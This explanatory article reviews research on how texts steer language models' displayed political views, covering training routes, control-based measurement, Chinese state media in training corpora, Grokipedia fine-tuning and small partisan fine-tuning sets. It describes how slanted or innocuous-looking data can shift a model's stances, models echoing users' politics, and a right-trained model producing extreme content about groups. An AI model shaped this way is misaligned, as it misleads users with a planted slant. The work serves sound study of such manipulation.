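# How Particular Texts Steer Language Models, and the Risks of What Models Are Allowed to Read

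## How a text reaches a language model, and what it means to say the text steered it

A large language model is a program that produces text by estimating which word is likely to come next. It learns to do this from a huge body of writing, including party manifestos, scripture, philosophy and propaganda as well as recipes and software manuals. It also takes in text after release, when users paste documents into it or, in many systems, when it searches the web on its own. Researchers have begun to measure whether particular texts change the political, moral or practical positions a model displays, while developers and governments decide which texts a model may read. All of them need to know how a text reached the model and what the model would have answered without it.

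### Next-token prediction

Software first cuts a text into tokens, which are common words or pieces of words. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) describes the usual method, which builds a vocabulary on the order of ten thousand tokens by repeatedly merging the neighbouring symbols that most often occur together. At each position in a text, the model uses the preceding tokens to assign a probability to every token in the vocabulary. To write, it picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats.

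Training adjusts the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine these probabilities, so that the token that really came next in the training text becomes more probable. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) gives the quantity that training minimises, the loss, in one line:

L(θ) = −Σ log P_θ(x_t | x_<t)

Here x_t is the token at position t, x_<t is all the tokens before it, and θ is the model's weights. Suppose a model gives the word "theft" a probability of 0.25 after the words "rent is". That token adds −log 0.25, about 1.39, to the loss. If adjusting the weights raises the probability to 0.5, the token adds only 0.69. The loss doesn't depend on whether the text is true or whether anyone approves of it. Training on a sentence makes the model better at predicting it in similar contexts, but only an experiment can show whether the model will also take the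 sentence's position when a user asks for advice.

### One pamphlet, four routes

Suppose someone writes a pamphlet of about 6,000 tokens calling for city councils to take over all rented housing. The pamphlet can affect a model through pretraining, midtraining, fine-tuning or the context.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The Allen Institute for AI made its scale public for the Olmo 3 family of models by releasing the complete training recipe. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens, so one copy of the pamphlet would make up about a billionth of the material. The pamphlet's author controls little beyond whether to put it online, because the developer decides how much weight it gets. The Olmo team removed duplicates across the whole corpus and repeated some documents that it rated highly, so a pamphlet with a hundred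 copies online might appear in the training data only once, or several times.

Pretraining changes the model's weights, and every later version of the model starts from them. Further training can weaken the effect of text the model read during pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) gave several models different writing about AI during pretraining, then gave them all the same post-training, the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. The models still differed afterward. To undo the exposure completely, a developer would have to repeat the pretraining run. For the larger Olmo 3 model, pretraining and the two shorter stages after it took about 47 days.

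Midtraining has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses the word for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically with less data than pretraining and more than post-training. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, which the team chose mainly to improve code, mathematics and question answering. The pamphlet's share of that mixture would be about sixty times its share of the pretraining data. Midtraining also changes the weights, and the change carries over into everything built on them. The developer has almost all the control, since it selects the documents for a purpose.

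Fine-tuning is further training on a comparatively small dataset. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) explains that supervised fine-tuning uses the same next-token objective as pretraining. Developers fine-tune their models on example conversations. The Olmo team then trained on pairs of better and worse answers and used reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. More people can control this stage than the earlier ones, because anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can fine-tune them again. A housing activist could train a copy on only the pamphlet and a few hundred questions and answers based on it. That copy would keep the change until someone trained it further, and the original weights would not change.

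The context is everything a model can read while it produces an answer. A user may paste the pamphlet into a conversation, or a retrieval system may fetch it from a database or the web because its wording matched a question about rents. An agent, meaning a model that takes a series of actions with tools and little human direction, may open it while working on something else. Reading the pamphlet does not change the model's weights, so its direct influence ends when it leaves the context, although a memory feature that carries notes between sessions can bring parts of it back. It is less certain how the influence develops while the pamphlet is still in the context. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen et al., 2025) measured shifts immediately after models had read or debated, and left their persistence to later studies. Control over the context is the most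 widely shared of all, because the user, the company that runs the application, the search engine and the owner of any page that an agent opens each have some.

In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) suggest that interventions in the weights may be more robust than interventions in the context. This claim is theoretical, and a strongly worded page in the context can still have a large effect on the next answer.

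### Steering as a difference between two conditions

Suppose the model favours public housing more after it has read the pamphlet. The author's argument may be the cause, but so may the mere presence of more text or the mention of housing. To separate these, a researcher compares the same model under two conditions. With T for the pamphlet and C for a control text of similar length, format and subject that does not take the pamphlet's side:

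steering by T = average score after exposure to T − average score after exposure to C

For the training routes, this requires two copies of one model that start with the same weights and receive the same amount of further training, one on T and the other on C. For the context route, one set of weights is enough. Geng and colleagues write p(y|x) for the probability of answer y to question x, and p(y|x,c) for its probability when context c comes first. The difference between these probabilities is the total shift after reading c. To isolate steering, the researcher compares p(y|x,T) with p(y|x,C).

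The following numbers are invented. A model rates its agreement with each of twenty statements in favour of public housing on a scale from 0 to 100, and a researcher averages the ratings.

| What the model read first | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 42 |
| A neutral account of tenancy law, 6,000 tokens long | 54 |
| The pamphlet | 58 |

The pamphlet appears to move the model by 16 points compared with no text, but it moves the model by only 4 points compared with the control. Any text of that length about housing would have produced the other 12 points.

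In *Reading Too Much into Context*, Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) gave five open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) a series of two-way choices, including some between remote and office work. Before each choice, the model read a real Reddit passage favouring one side, a neutral passage, or nothing. Compared with no text, neutral passages about workplaces raised the probability of choosing remote work by 7.87 percentage points. Opinions favouring remote work therefore had an effect of about 20 points compared with no text, but only 12.15 compared with neutral passages. Opinions favouring the office raised the probability of choosing office work by about 8 points compared with no text and 15.68 compared with neutral passages. Each topic had only five situations, and the confidence intervals for the neutral shift and for both effects measured against neutral passages include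 zero. The results show how much the choice of baseline can matter, but they don't establish that neutral text has an effect of its own. For buying versus renting a home, the effects of opinions compared with neutral passages were clearly above zero, at 23.19 and 32.35 points.

The choice of control determines what the subtraction removes. Zheng and colleagues also used neutral passages about unrelated subjects such as baking and astronomy, which control for the presence of extra text but not for its topic. A researcher can also compare two opposed texts directly. The gap between the remote-work and office-work opinions was 27.83 points regardless of the baseline, but that figure does not measure how much of the movement each opinion produced.

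Engineers also use "steering" for a different technique, in which they directly alter a model's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer). In one version, described in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026), the researcher records the activations for two contrasting completions, takes the average difference, and adds a multiple of it to the activations while the model runs. Steering by text doesn't involve access to the activations.

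### Four things that look like steering

A user who asks for a summary of the pamphlet will get sentences in favour of public ownership, which report its author's position. Anthropic draws a related distinction in its constitution, the document that sets out how its Claude models should behave, between sincere assertions and performative ones, which both parties know are not a direct expression of the speaker's own views. Persuasive essays and lists of counterarguments count as performative. The constitution also allows Claude to answer within an evident framework, for example by explaining what a tarot card means without making any claim about whether tarot can predict the future.

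Role-play can shift a model's answers with very little text. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave models a one-sentence identity, such as philosopher, tax accountant, or tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes, and then surveyed their worldviews. The identity that involved tax evasion changed the most positions, although its sentence contains no argument for any of them. If a researcher tells a model to answer as the author of a pamphlet, the model's agreement with the pamphlet shows that it followed the instruction.

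Agreement with the user is harder to separate from the text's effect, because people often reveal what they think of the documents they share. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models survey questions, with and without a short biography of the user. The models' answers became more liberal when the biography identified the user as liberal, and more conservative when it identified the user as conservative. A user who pastes in the pamphlet and calls it brilliant therefore adds two influences, the pamphlet and their opinion of it. Experimenters can separate these by keeping everything about the user constant across T and C and presenting both texts without comment.

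Finally, a text may correct a factual error. If the pamphlet cites a census figure for empty flats and the model uses it to replace a wrong figure, the model has used evidence as it should. A resulting change in the model's policy view is harder to classify, because facts can be good reasons to change one's mind. One solution is to use a control text with the same facts but no advocacy. Zheng and colleagues used a different solution in a shopping task where listed prices and specifications determined the correct product. They added reviews about packaging and other matters outside the buyer's requirements, so any resulting switch to the wrong product could not count as learning.

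Suppose a user asks a model to explain why a fascist tract's author places the state above the individual. A good explanation will contain fascist claims, so counting them would only measure how well the model explained the tract. To test whether the tract steered the model, a researcher then asks it questions that do not concern the tract, such as whether courts should be able to overrule an elected government. In separate runs, the researcher asks the same model the same questions after it has explained a control text, such as a neutral history of constitutions from the same period. The tract steered the model if the model grants the courts less power, on average, after the tract than after the control text, and the gap exceeds the ordinary variation between runs. If the average answers match, the tract did not steer the model on those questions.

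This holds even if the explanation was hostile. In the shopping task, reviews that criticised the inferior product raised the probability of choosing it by 17.10 points, nearly as much as the 19.24 points from reviews that praised it. However, the model may treat the follow-up question as part of the same exercise and answer on the author's behalf. Stating that the exercise is over reduces this risk but does not remove it.

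### Measuring displayed values

The oldest instrument is the political questionnaire. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues took their baseline questions from the national election surveys of Britain, the United States and Australia and put them on a common five-point scale. Because models tend to agree with any statement they are given, the team also wrote statements from opposing sides for some questions and reversed the scoring for one side. When the researchers swapped loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" for "illegal immigrants", the answers changed sides in 16.9% of matched pairs for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed models. A study of steering must therefore word its questions identically in both conditions. It must also account for shifts in questionnaire scores that follow fine-tuning of any kind.

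In a forced choice, the model must pick one of two options. The researcher either samples many answers or reads the probability of each label. Because models may favour whichever option comes first, Zheng and colleagues presented each question in both orders. Their main experiment also varied the prompt format, which produced up to 2,880 sampled choices per model in each condition. Forced choice gives precise figures, but it excludes a reply that a user might well get in practice, that the answer depends on the circumstances.

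Free-text answers avoid that restriction, but they have to be scored, and researchers commonly use another model to do it. That model can be biased, so its scores need to be checked against human judgement.

Researchers can measure what a model does by looking at its tool choices. Geng and colleagues gave models tasks in which each action implied a position. Choosing a vegan restaurant, for example, implied support for veganism. A second model then judged which position the chosen action implied. After ten rounds of debate on moral and safety questions, GPT-5's stated positions had changed in 54.7% of cases and its actions in 40.6%, so a questionnaire alone would have been a poor guide to its actions.

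None of these instruments settles whether a model holds convictions. Lopez-Sola and colleagues use "belief" in a functional sense, meaning that a model believes something to the extent that treating it as a believer helps explain and predict its behaviour. They add that such states may be only what the philosopher David Chalmers calls quasi-beliefs, which explain behaviour in some of the same ways that beliefs do. Some philosophers go further. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that language-model agents can have beliefs and desires on a wide range of theories. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) finds some evidence for such states under interpretationism, the view that to have a belief is to be best explained as having it, but acknowledges that no theory of belief is generally accepted. The term "displayed values" avoids the dispute because it covers only the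 preferences and positions that appear in a model's answers and actions. Geng and colleagues limit their claims in the same way and leave internal states to future work.

### Selective access

Whoever controls a route can also control which texts reach the model through it. A model has one-sided exposure when it reads the pamphlet but never the landlords' reply, whether a developer chose the documents or a search engine ranked them.

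Withheld texts are those that a developer or operator keeps from the model. Researchers can see their effect only by comparing a model that did not read them with one that did, and that comparison also needs a control. When Tice and colleagues removed writing about AI from a training corpus, their filter flagged 9.30% of the pretraining documents. They filled the gap with repeated samples of the remaining text so that the filtered model would not get less training.

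Forbidden texts are those that law, an owner or a developer has put off limits because they are dangerous, political or confidential. An agent can still technically access some of them, so a researcher has to establish both whether the agent will open them and what they change if it does.

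## Political texts in the bulk training data

Feng, Park and colleagues' *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023) was an early test of whether political text in bulk training changes a model. They continued the pretraining of RoBERTa and GPT-2, two models that are very small by current standards, on partisan American text. They used news articles and, separately, Reddit posts, each drawn from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning sources. They then gave each model the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 statements that places a respondent on an economic axis and a social axis, each running from −10 to 10.

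Left-leaning text generally moved the models toward the left or liberal end, and right-leaning text moved them the other way. Training RoBERTa on left-leaning Reddit posts produced the most noticeable shift, moving its social score from about 3 on the authoritarian side to about 3 on the libertarian side. Most other shifts were small, so Feng and colleagues suggested that the leaning a model acquires in its original pretraining is hard to change. The experiment did not measure how much partisan text developers' own corpora contain.

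### The political slant of open corpora

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) measured the political leaning of the training data for three open models, Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, which they chose because the training corpora do not overlap. They took random samples from most of the datasets and left out code, mathematics and text in languages other than English. Two language models then labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, where neutral included both centrist politics and text with no political content.

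| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3 pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3 midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2 pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Olmo 3 example conversations | Post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
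| Olmo 3 preference pairs | Post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Politically slanted documents are rare in all six datasets, and they lean left more often than right. The imbalance is largest in the post-training data, although that data has a smaller share of slanted documents.

The labels contain errors. On American news articles that people had rated, the classifier correctly identified 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones. Since it missed a larger share of the left-leaning articles, the true imbalance may be larger than the table shows. It also assigned a slant to 14% of the articles people had rated neutral, so the table's percentages are approximate.

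Ceron and colleagues then compared the positions in the documents with the positions of the models on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare. For each issue, they scored a corpus as

stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

where S is the number of documents that support the policy and O the number that oppose it. If 300 documents favour a larger welfare state and 100 oppose it, the score is 0.5. To score the models, they used 239 statements from European voting advice applications, which match voters with parties. They put each statement to the model in 72 versions, including paraphrases and negations, and sampled 30 answers to each version.

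The corpora's scores and the models' scores had a correlation of 0.88, and most models already resembled the corpora before post-training, as one would expect if models take their displayed values from their training data. However, every corpus leaned left, and the pretraining corpora took very similar positions on the eight issues. The audit therefore had no model trained on a right-leaning corpus, and the correlation cannot show how such a model would have answered.

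### Chinese state media on the open web

A government can put a large amount of text on the web without having any AI company in mind. In six studies, Waight, Yang and colleagues followed such text from Chinese newspapers to the answers of commercial chatbots (*State media control influences large language models*, *Nature*, 2026). They started with 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to central government scripts, then added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches users Xi Jinping's political thought. They call the combined material "state-coordinated media".

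The first study looked for this material in CulturaX, an open training dataset built from Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. The Chinese part of CulturaX has about 189 million documents. The researchers split each document into overlapping runs of five words and scored the similarity of two documents' runs from 0 to 1. They counted a score of at least 0.2 as a match. Two documents with 1,000 distinct runs each would reach that score if they shared 200. Research assistants examined pairs just above the threshold and judged that at least 85.6% involved copying, either between the two documents or from a third source.

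By this measure, more than 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX, matched state-coordinated media. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia's own website. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because it counts copied state-coordinated media text from anywhere on the web but only counts Wikipedia text from Wikipedia's own site. When the researchers also searched for copied Wikipedia text, state-coordinated media still had 12 times as many matches.

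The share was much higher among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, where between 3.28% and 23.98% matched. Documents about football and the weather stayed near the overall rate. Most matching documents contained only some passages of the official text, and only 12% came from a known government or news domain. A developer who tried to exclude state propaganda by blocking those domains would therefore miss most of it.

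CulturaX is open, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their models' training data, so in their second study Waight and colleagues looked for signs of memorisation instead. They selected 1,000 twenty-word phrases characteristic of state-coordinated media and 1,000 characteristic of other Chinese web text. They gave five commercial models the first ten words of each phrase and checked how closely the continuation resembled the real ending, allowing for small differences such as punctuation. The models reproduced between 3% and almost 10% of the state-media phrases, a rate at least as high as for the other phrases.

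Official language is formulaic, so a model might guess an ending it had never seen. To check this, the researchers looked up how each opening continued in a sample of about 9.5 million documents. Only 6.47% of the state openings had a single ending in the sample, compared with 44% of the ordinary ones. The state phrases were thus harder to guess, which makes memorisation the better explanation. The models had therefore probably encountered the phrases in training, but the test does not measure any effect on their political answers.

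### Three corpora and one model

The third study measured that effect by changing what a model trained on. Waight and colleagues used Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta whose original training data contained very little Chinese. They made three copies and gave each one additional pretraining on a different Chinese corpus:

- **Scripted news:** newspaper articles that followed government scripts.
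- **Unscripted state news:** other articles from state-controlled media, which the researchers matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length.
- **Random web text:** CulturaX documents of similar length, after the removal of any that resembled state-coordinated media.

They saved each copy after every 6,400 examples, up to 64,000, and fine-tuned every saved version on the same set of mostly English instructions so that it could answer questions. They also fine-tuned the original Llama 2 on these instructions and used it as the base model. All the models then answered 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o compared each answer with the base model's and chose the one more favourable to China. If the extra training had no effect, GPT-4o would choose the new model's answer about 50% of the time.

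After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. The other two corpora also raised favourability, but by less. Without those comparisons, the 80% figure would be hard to interpret, because scripted news differs from Llama 2's original training data in several ways. It is in Chinese, it is news, it covers Chinese politics and it uses the government's wording.

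The random web text shows how much of the change comes from adding Chinese text of any kind. The unscripted news matches the scripted articles in language, genre and, roughly, subject matter, so it is the closest control for the scripts. The steering effect of the scripts is the difference in results between the scripted and unscripted news.

The answers to the question "Is China an autocracy?" illustrate the pattern:

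| Additional pretraining | Answer, in summary |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
| Random web text | Yes, under the leadership of the Communist Party |
| Unscripted state news | No, the system is a hybrid |
| Scripted news | No, China is a socialist democracy |

Other questions gave less orderly results. Asked whether local elections in China are fair, the model trained with unscripted news answered yes but then listed several unfair rules. The model trained with random web text answered yes without reservation and wrongly described China's electoral system as multi-party.

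The two news corpora are also imperfectly matched. The researchers grouped articles into broad categories, such as local politics or business and finance, so scripted and unscripted articles in the same category could still cover different events. Some of the remaining gap may therefore come from subject matter rather than wording.

A win also counts the same whether the new answer is slightly or much more favourable. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o rate each answer without comparing it to the base model's, and scripted news again had the largest effect. The main conclusions held when they repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B. The effect weakened when they translated the fine-tuning instructions into Chinese, so later training can reduce it.

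Training on scripted news also affected answers in other languages. The effects were largest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, whose writing systems share many tokens with simplified Chinese, followed by Korean. English answers also became more favourable to China, but less so than Chinese answers. Answers to questions about other countries changed much less.

The experiment shows that scripted news can change a model's answers, but the size of the effect may not carry over to commercial models. The Chinese articles came at the end of Llama 2's pretraining, and text that comes late tends to have more influence. The articles also made up all of the additional training data, whereas documents with state-coordinated text make up 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. Waight and colleagues say they do not know how closely their procedure resembles commercial training.

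### The same question in Chinese and English

Outside researchers cannot retrain a commercial model to test whether state-coordinated media has influenced it, but they can ask it the same question in different languages. Models tend to rely more on Chinese training text when they answer in Chinese. If this media has influenced them, their answers about Chinese politics should be more favourable in Chinese than in English.

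In the fourth study, Waight and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages. They translated the answers so that each pair appeared in one language, and nine research assistants chose the more favourable answer without knowing which language it came from. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time for questions about other subjects, which is no different from guessing. The researchers had registered the test's design in advance.

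They then used language models as judges to compare more systems and countries. The answer to the Chinese prompt was more favourable to China in 68.8% of cases for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Each company's larger model showed the larger difference. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States.

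These comparisons test the effect of the prompt's language, which the researchers controlled, and are only indirect evidence about training data. People who write in Chinese may view China more positively than people who write in English, even without state involvement, and a model could learn that difference too. Developers may also give their models different amounts of post-training in the two languages.

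The researchers also compared GPT-4o with DeepSeek-R1, a model from a Chinese company subject to Chinese regulation. DeepSeek-R1 gave the more pro-China answer 99% of the time. A government with authority over a developer can influence its model more directly than through the contents of the web.

In the fifth study, the researchers repeated the audit with questions that people had actually asked. They took 822 Chinese prompts mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had shared in return for free access. They added 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. Again, all the commercial models in the test gave more favourable answers in Chinese.

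The researchers estimated that about 1.7% of the Chinese conversations in WildChat began with a prompt about Chinese politics. Nearly half of those prompts asked for a piece of writing, such as a school essay or a work document, and about 30% asked for information or an opinion. A favourable slant could therefore end up in texts that users submit or publish as their own.

### Press freedom in 37 countries

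In their sixth study, Waight and colleagues looked for the same pattern outside China. They chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of the national language, so that each country's own media were likely to supply much of the text in that language. They asked four models about each country, its institutions and its leaders, in the national language and in English. They compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, an annual rating by Reporters Without Borders.

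In countries with less press freedom, the models' answers about the country tended to be more favourable in the national language than in English. In countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were similar, or slightly less favourable in the national language. This pattern generally disappeared when the questions were about the United States or China, so it does not reflect a more positive tone in certain languages. It held when the researchers used Spanish instead of English for comparison, and it held for three of the four models when they used Chinese.

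This evidence is correlational. Countries with little press freedom also differ from the others in wealth, in how much text exists in their languages and perhaps in how their citizens write about politics. Only six of the 37 countries, including Vietnam, Türkiye and Turkmenistan, fall into the index's lowest category, so the result for the most restrictive countries depends on few cases.

Only the third study changed the training data and measured the result, using small open-weight models. The first describes one open dataset, the second infers what was in commercial models' training data, and the other three compare answers whose causes the researchers could not control. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each piece of evidence has other possible explanations and that none is decisive alone. They argue that state control of the media best explains all six studies together. A sceptic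 could accept every result and still doubt how much of the difference in commercial models comes from state media rather than from ordinary writing in the same language.

The commercial models in the main audits date from 2024 or earlier. The researchers report replicating the memorisation test, the comparison of Chinese and English, and the comparison of countries on the newest models available when the article appeared. The results are on an interactive website by Waight and colleagues. The pattern therefore also appears in newer models, but the replications add no evidence about its cause, since none of them involved new training. Future models might lose the difference between languages if developers translated every question into English internally. The test could then miss a political slant that remained in the training data.

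### Censorship as an unplanned filter

State control of the media also removes text from the web. A crawler can only collect pages it can open, so a corpus built from the web lacks whatever censors have deleted. The effect resembles data filtering, except that the developer did not choose the filter and may not know what is missing. The economics of news can also tilt a corpus toward state-approved text. Waight and colleagues point out that state-owned outlets often offer their articles for free, while publishers such as the *New York Times* are suing to keep AI companies from using theirs.

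Two members of the same team, Yang and Roberts, had studied this problem before chatbots became common. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021), they compared Baidu Baike, a Chinese encyclopedia subject to censorship, with Chinese Wikipedia, which is not. They trained word embeddings on each, which represent words as lists of numbers so that words used in similar ways have similar numbers. The two encyclopedias produced different associations for political concepts such as democracy and freedom. The difference could come from deletions, self-censorship or the different people who write for each site.

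Censorship might also help explain why random Chinese web text made Llama 2 more favourable to China. The researchers had removed documents that resembled state-coordinated media from that corpus, but they could not restore criticism that censors had deleted. More positive attitudes among ordinary writers would produce the same result. Llama 2 had also been trained on so little Chinese that any Chinese text might have changed its answers. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because it had no uncensored version of the same web text for comparison.

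The study of 37 countries offers some indirect evidence. When the researchers replaced the press freedom index with ratings of how often each government blocks political information online, the pattern remained. But governments that block information often promote their own as well, so this result does not isolate the effect of censorship. Waight and colleagues believe the influence of state media on commercial models has so far been unintentional, but warn that governments could begin to publish text in order to influence models.

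### Matched articles from Wikipedia and Grokipedia

Two encyclopedias that cover the same subjects allow a closer comparison than two collections of news. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) used Wikipedia and Grokipedia, which Elon Musk's company xAI generates with AI. Other researchers have found that Grokipedia's content and sources lean to the right of Wikipedia's. The team found 52,304 political articles that exist in both and trained separate copies of two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, on each encyclopedia's versions. Each copy received about 165 to 172 million tokens with the same training settings.

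The experiment measured how readily the models endorsed the arguments of left-leaning and right-leaning users in a debate, not the models' own political positions. Another language model played the user and defended a position on one of the Political Compass Test's statements over five turns. Users of every political orientation defended both sides of each statement, which separated the political leaning of an argument from the position it supported. A left-leaning user might oppose a tax increase because it burdens workers, while a right-leaning user might oppose the same increase as state overreach.

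A panel of language models judged whether the final reply challenged, qualified, accepted or amplified the user's argument. The team counted accepting or amplifying the argument as adoption. The main outcome was the adoption rate for left-leaning users minus the rate for right-leaning users, adjusted for the position they defended and other differences.

| Model | No extra training | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
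|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +16.2 points | +13.1 points | −1.2 points |
| Qwen3-32B | +14.3 points | +8.6 points | +0.1 points |

A positive number means the model adopted left-leaning users' arguments more often. After training on Grokipedia, neither model's gap was statistically distinguishable from zero. Compared with Wikipedia, Grokipedia moved the smaller model by 14.4 points and the larger one by 8.5, and both differences were clearly above zero.

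Training on Wikipedia, the control text, also narrowed the gap. For Qwen3-32B, Grokipedia reduced the gap by 14.2 points compared with no extra training, and Wikipedia reduced it by 5.7 points, about 40% of Grokipedia's apparent effect.

The results do not show that Grokipedia made the models conservative, because a model could keep the same opinion on taxation and still become less receptive to left-leaning users who argue about it, or more receptive to right-leaning ones. The team used a single random seed for all its runs, so the results do not show how much the gap would vary between repeated runs. The articles matched by subject, but they could differ in style, sources and factual claims as well as in political slant. The experiment attributes the change to the choice of encyclopedia but does not identify which of these differences caused it.

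## Fine-tuning on small sets of political text

The encyclopedia experiment trained each copy of a model on at least 165 million tokens of articles. Fine-tuning can change the political views a model expresses with about a thousandth as much text. Fine-tuning examples are usually questions with answers, unlike the news articles used for further pretraining, so the model learns directly how to reply to a user. A company might fine-tune a model on tax or personnel policy without expecting its answers about prisons or the environment to change.

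### Openly partisan examples

Chen, He and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*. They collected about 1,000 questions on each of six topics, including immigration, race, science, and gender and sexuality, and had GPT-4 write a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each question. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 on one side's answers about one topic, after removing questions that touched on the other five. GPT-4 labelled each fine-tuned model's answers as left (−1), neutral (0) or right (1), and the researchers averaged the scores.

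Before fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B scored −0.66 on economic questions. It moved right to +0.59 after training on right-leaning answers about gender and sexuality, and left to −0.94 after training on left-leaning ones. A hundred examples were enough to produce a clear shift on the economy and on race. The shift also appeared when partisan examples made up about 2% of the training data, with 1,000 mixed into 52,000 ordinary instructions.

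These scores may exaggerate what an ordinary user would see. The prompt for collecting answers included an instruction to align with a specific political leaning, with neutral as one of the choices, so the scores partly reflect which leaning the model chose when told to choose one. GPT-4 also wrote the training answers and graded the results, although the shifts were in the same directions on the Political Compass Test and with a second model as judge.

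In *Llama meets EU*, Chalkidis and Brandl (2024) fine-tuned separate copies of Llama 2 13B Chat on speeches by members of five groups in the European Parliament, treating each speech as the answer to a question about the topic of its debate. They then tested the copies on 22 statements from a questionnaire that helped voters compare parties before the 2019 European election.

The copies for the Greens and for Identity and Democracy, a far-right group, matched their groups' positions well. The copy for the centre-right European People's Party did not, although that party supplied 25,455 speeches and Identity and Democracy only 6,970. Chalkidis and Brandl suggest that a broad party whose members disagree has no single ideology for a model to learn. They found that the copies' multiple-choice answers often contradicted the explanations that followed, so they rated the explanations by hand.

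### Two hundred questions about economics

Both experiments used plainly political text. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) tested whether harmless-looking text could have the same effect. They took 200 questions about economics, such as what determines the best tax base, and prepared three answers to each. The right-leaning answers stress free markets and the costs of taxation, the left-leaning ones stress inequality and redistribution, and the balanced ones weigh efficiency against fairness. All three sets use dry academic prose, make defensible claims, keep to economics and pass automated moderation. They fine-tuned a separate copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on each set for four epochs, or passes through the data.

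They call the outcome ideological generalisation, a shift in views on many topics after fine-tuning on slanted data about one. For a question p and a dimension k, such as social values, they define the shift as

Δ_k(p) = s̄_k(p, m_ft) − s̄_k(p, m_base)

Here m_ft is the fine-tuned model, m_base is the original, and s̄ is the average score of several answers to the same question. GPT-4.1 scores each answer from 0 (right-wing) to 1 (left-wing). If the original model averages 0.55 on a question about prison sentences and the fine-tuned one averages 0.30, the shift is −0.25. The "breadth" of generalisation is the range of topics outside the training data on which the average shift clearly differs from zero.

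The researchers tested ten such topics. The table gives six of them and the average of all ten.

| Topic of the question | Right-leaning data | Balanced data | Left-leaning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.32 | −0.11 | +0.20 |
| Environment and nature | −0.25 | −0.10 | +0.17 |
| Health and medicine | −0.17 | −0.05 | +0.23 |
| History before 1900 | −0.20 | −0.05 | +0.23 |
| Personal relationships | −0.19 | −0.03 | +0.15 |
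| Cultural taste | −0.13 | −0.02 | +0.20 |
| Average of ten topics | −0.20 | −0.05 | +0.19 |

Every shift on a single topic in the table is statistically distinguishable from zero, including those for the balanced data. The right-leaning and left-leaning sets had effects of about equal size compared with the original model, but compared with the balanced answers, the control text, the right-leaning set steered the model by 0.15 and the left-leaning set by 0.25.

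The fine-tuned models' answers also shifted on everyday matters such as food and holidays. Their accuracy on a test of school mathematics stayed within one percentage point of the original model's, so a company that checked only for lost ability would have missed these changes.

Datasets closer to commercial use had similar effects. Fine-tuning on 50 answers to workplace questions, written in the style of a consultant who explains individual complaints as systemic problems, moved GPT-4.1 left by 0.15 on average. Sets of 62 answers about business and finance had about three quarters of the effect of the academic sets.

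### Extreme answers

Graham and colleagues also measured how often the models expressed extreme views. They first used 85 prompts about far-right ideas, and many of the prompts pushed the model toward an extreme reply. On a scale from 0 to 1, average extremity was 0.09 for the original model and 0.28 for both the right-trained and balanced models, so the increase is weak evidence that right-leaning content in particular makes a model more extreme.

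The two models differed when asked eight questions without any such pressure, each about what the model thought of a group or topic, such as immigrants or gay marriage. The researchers collected 20 answers to each question from every model. The judge found extreme content in 28% of the right-trained model's answers, 1% of the left-trained model's, and none of the balanced or original model's. The right-trained model's rate ranged from 70% on the question about Jewish people to zero on those about gay marriage and women in leadership. Because there were only eight questions, the 95% confidence interval for its 28% average is wide, from 7% to 48%.

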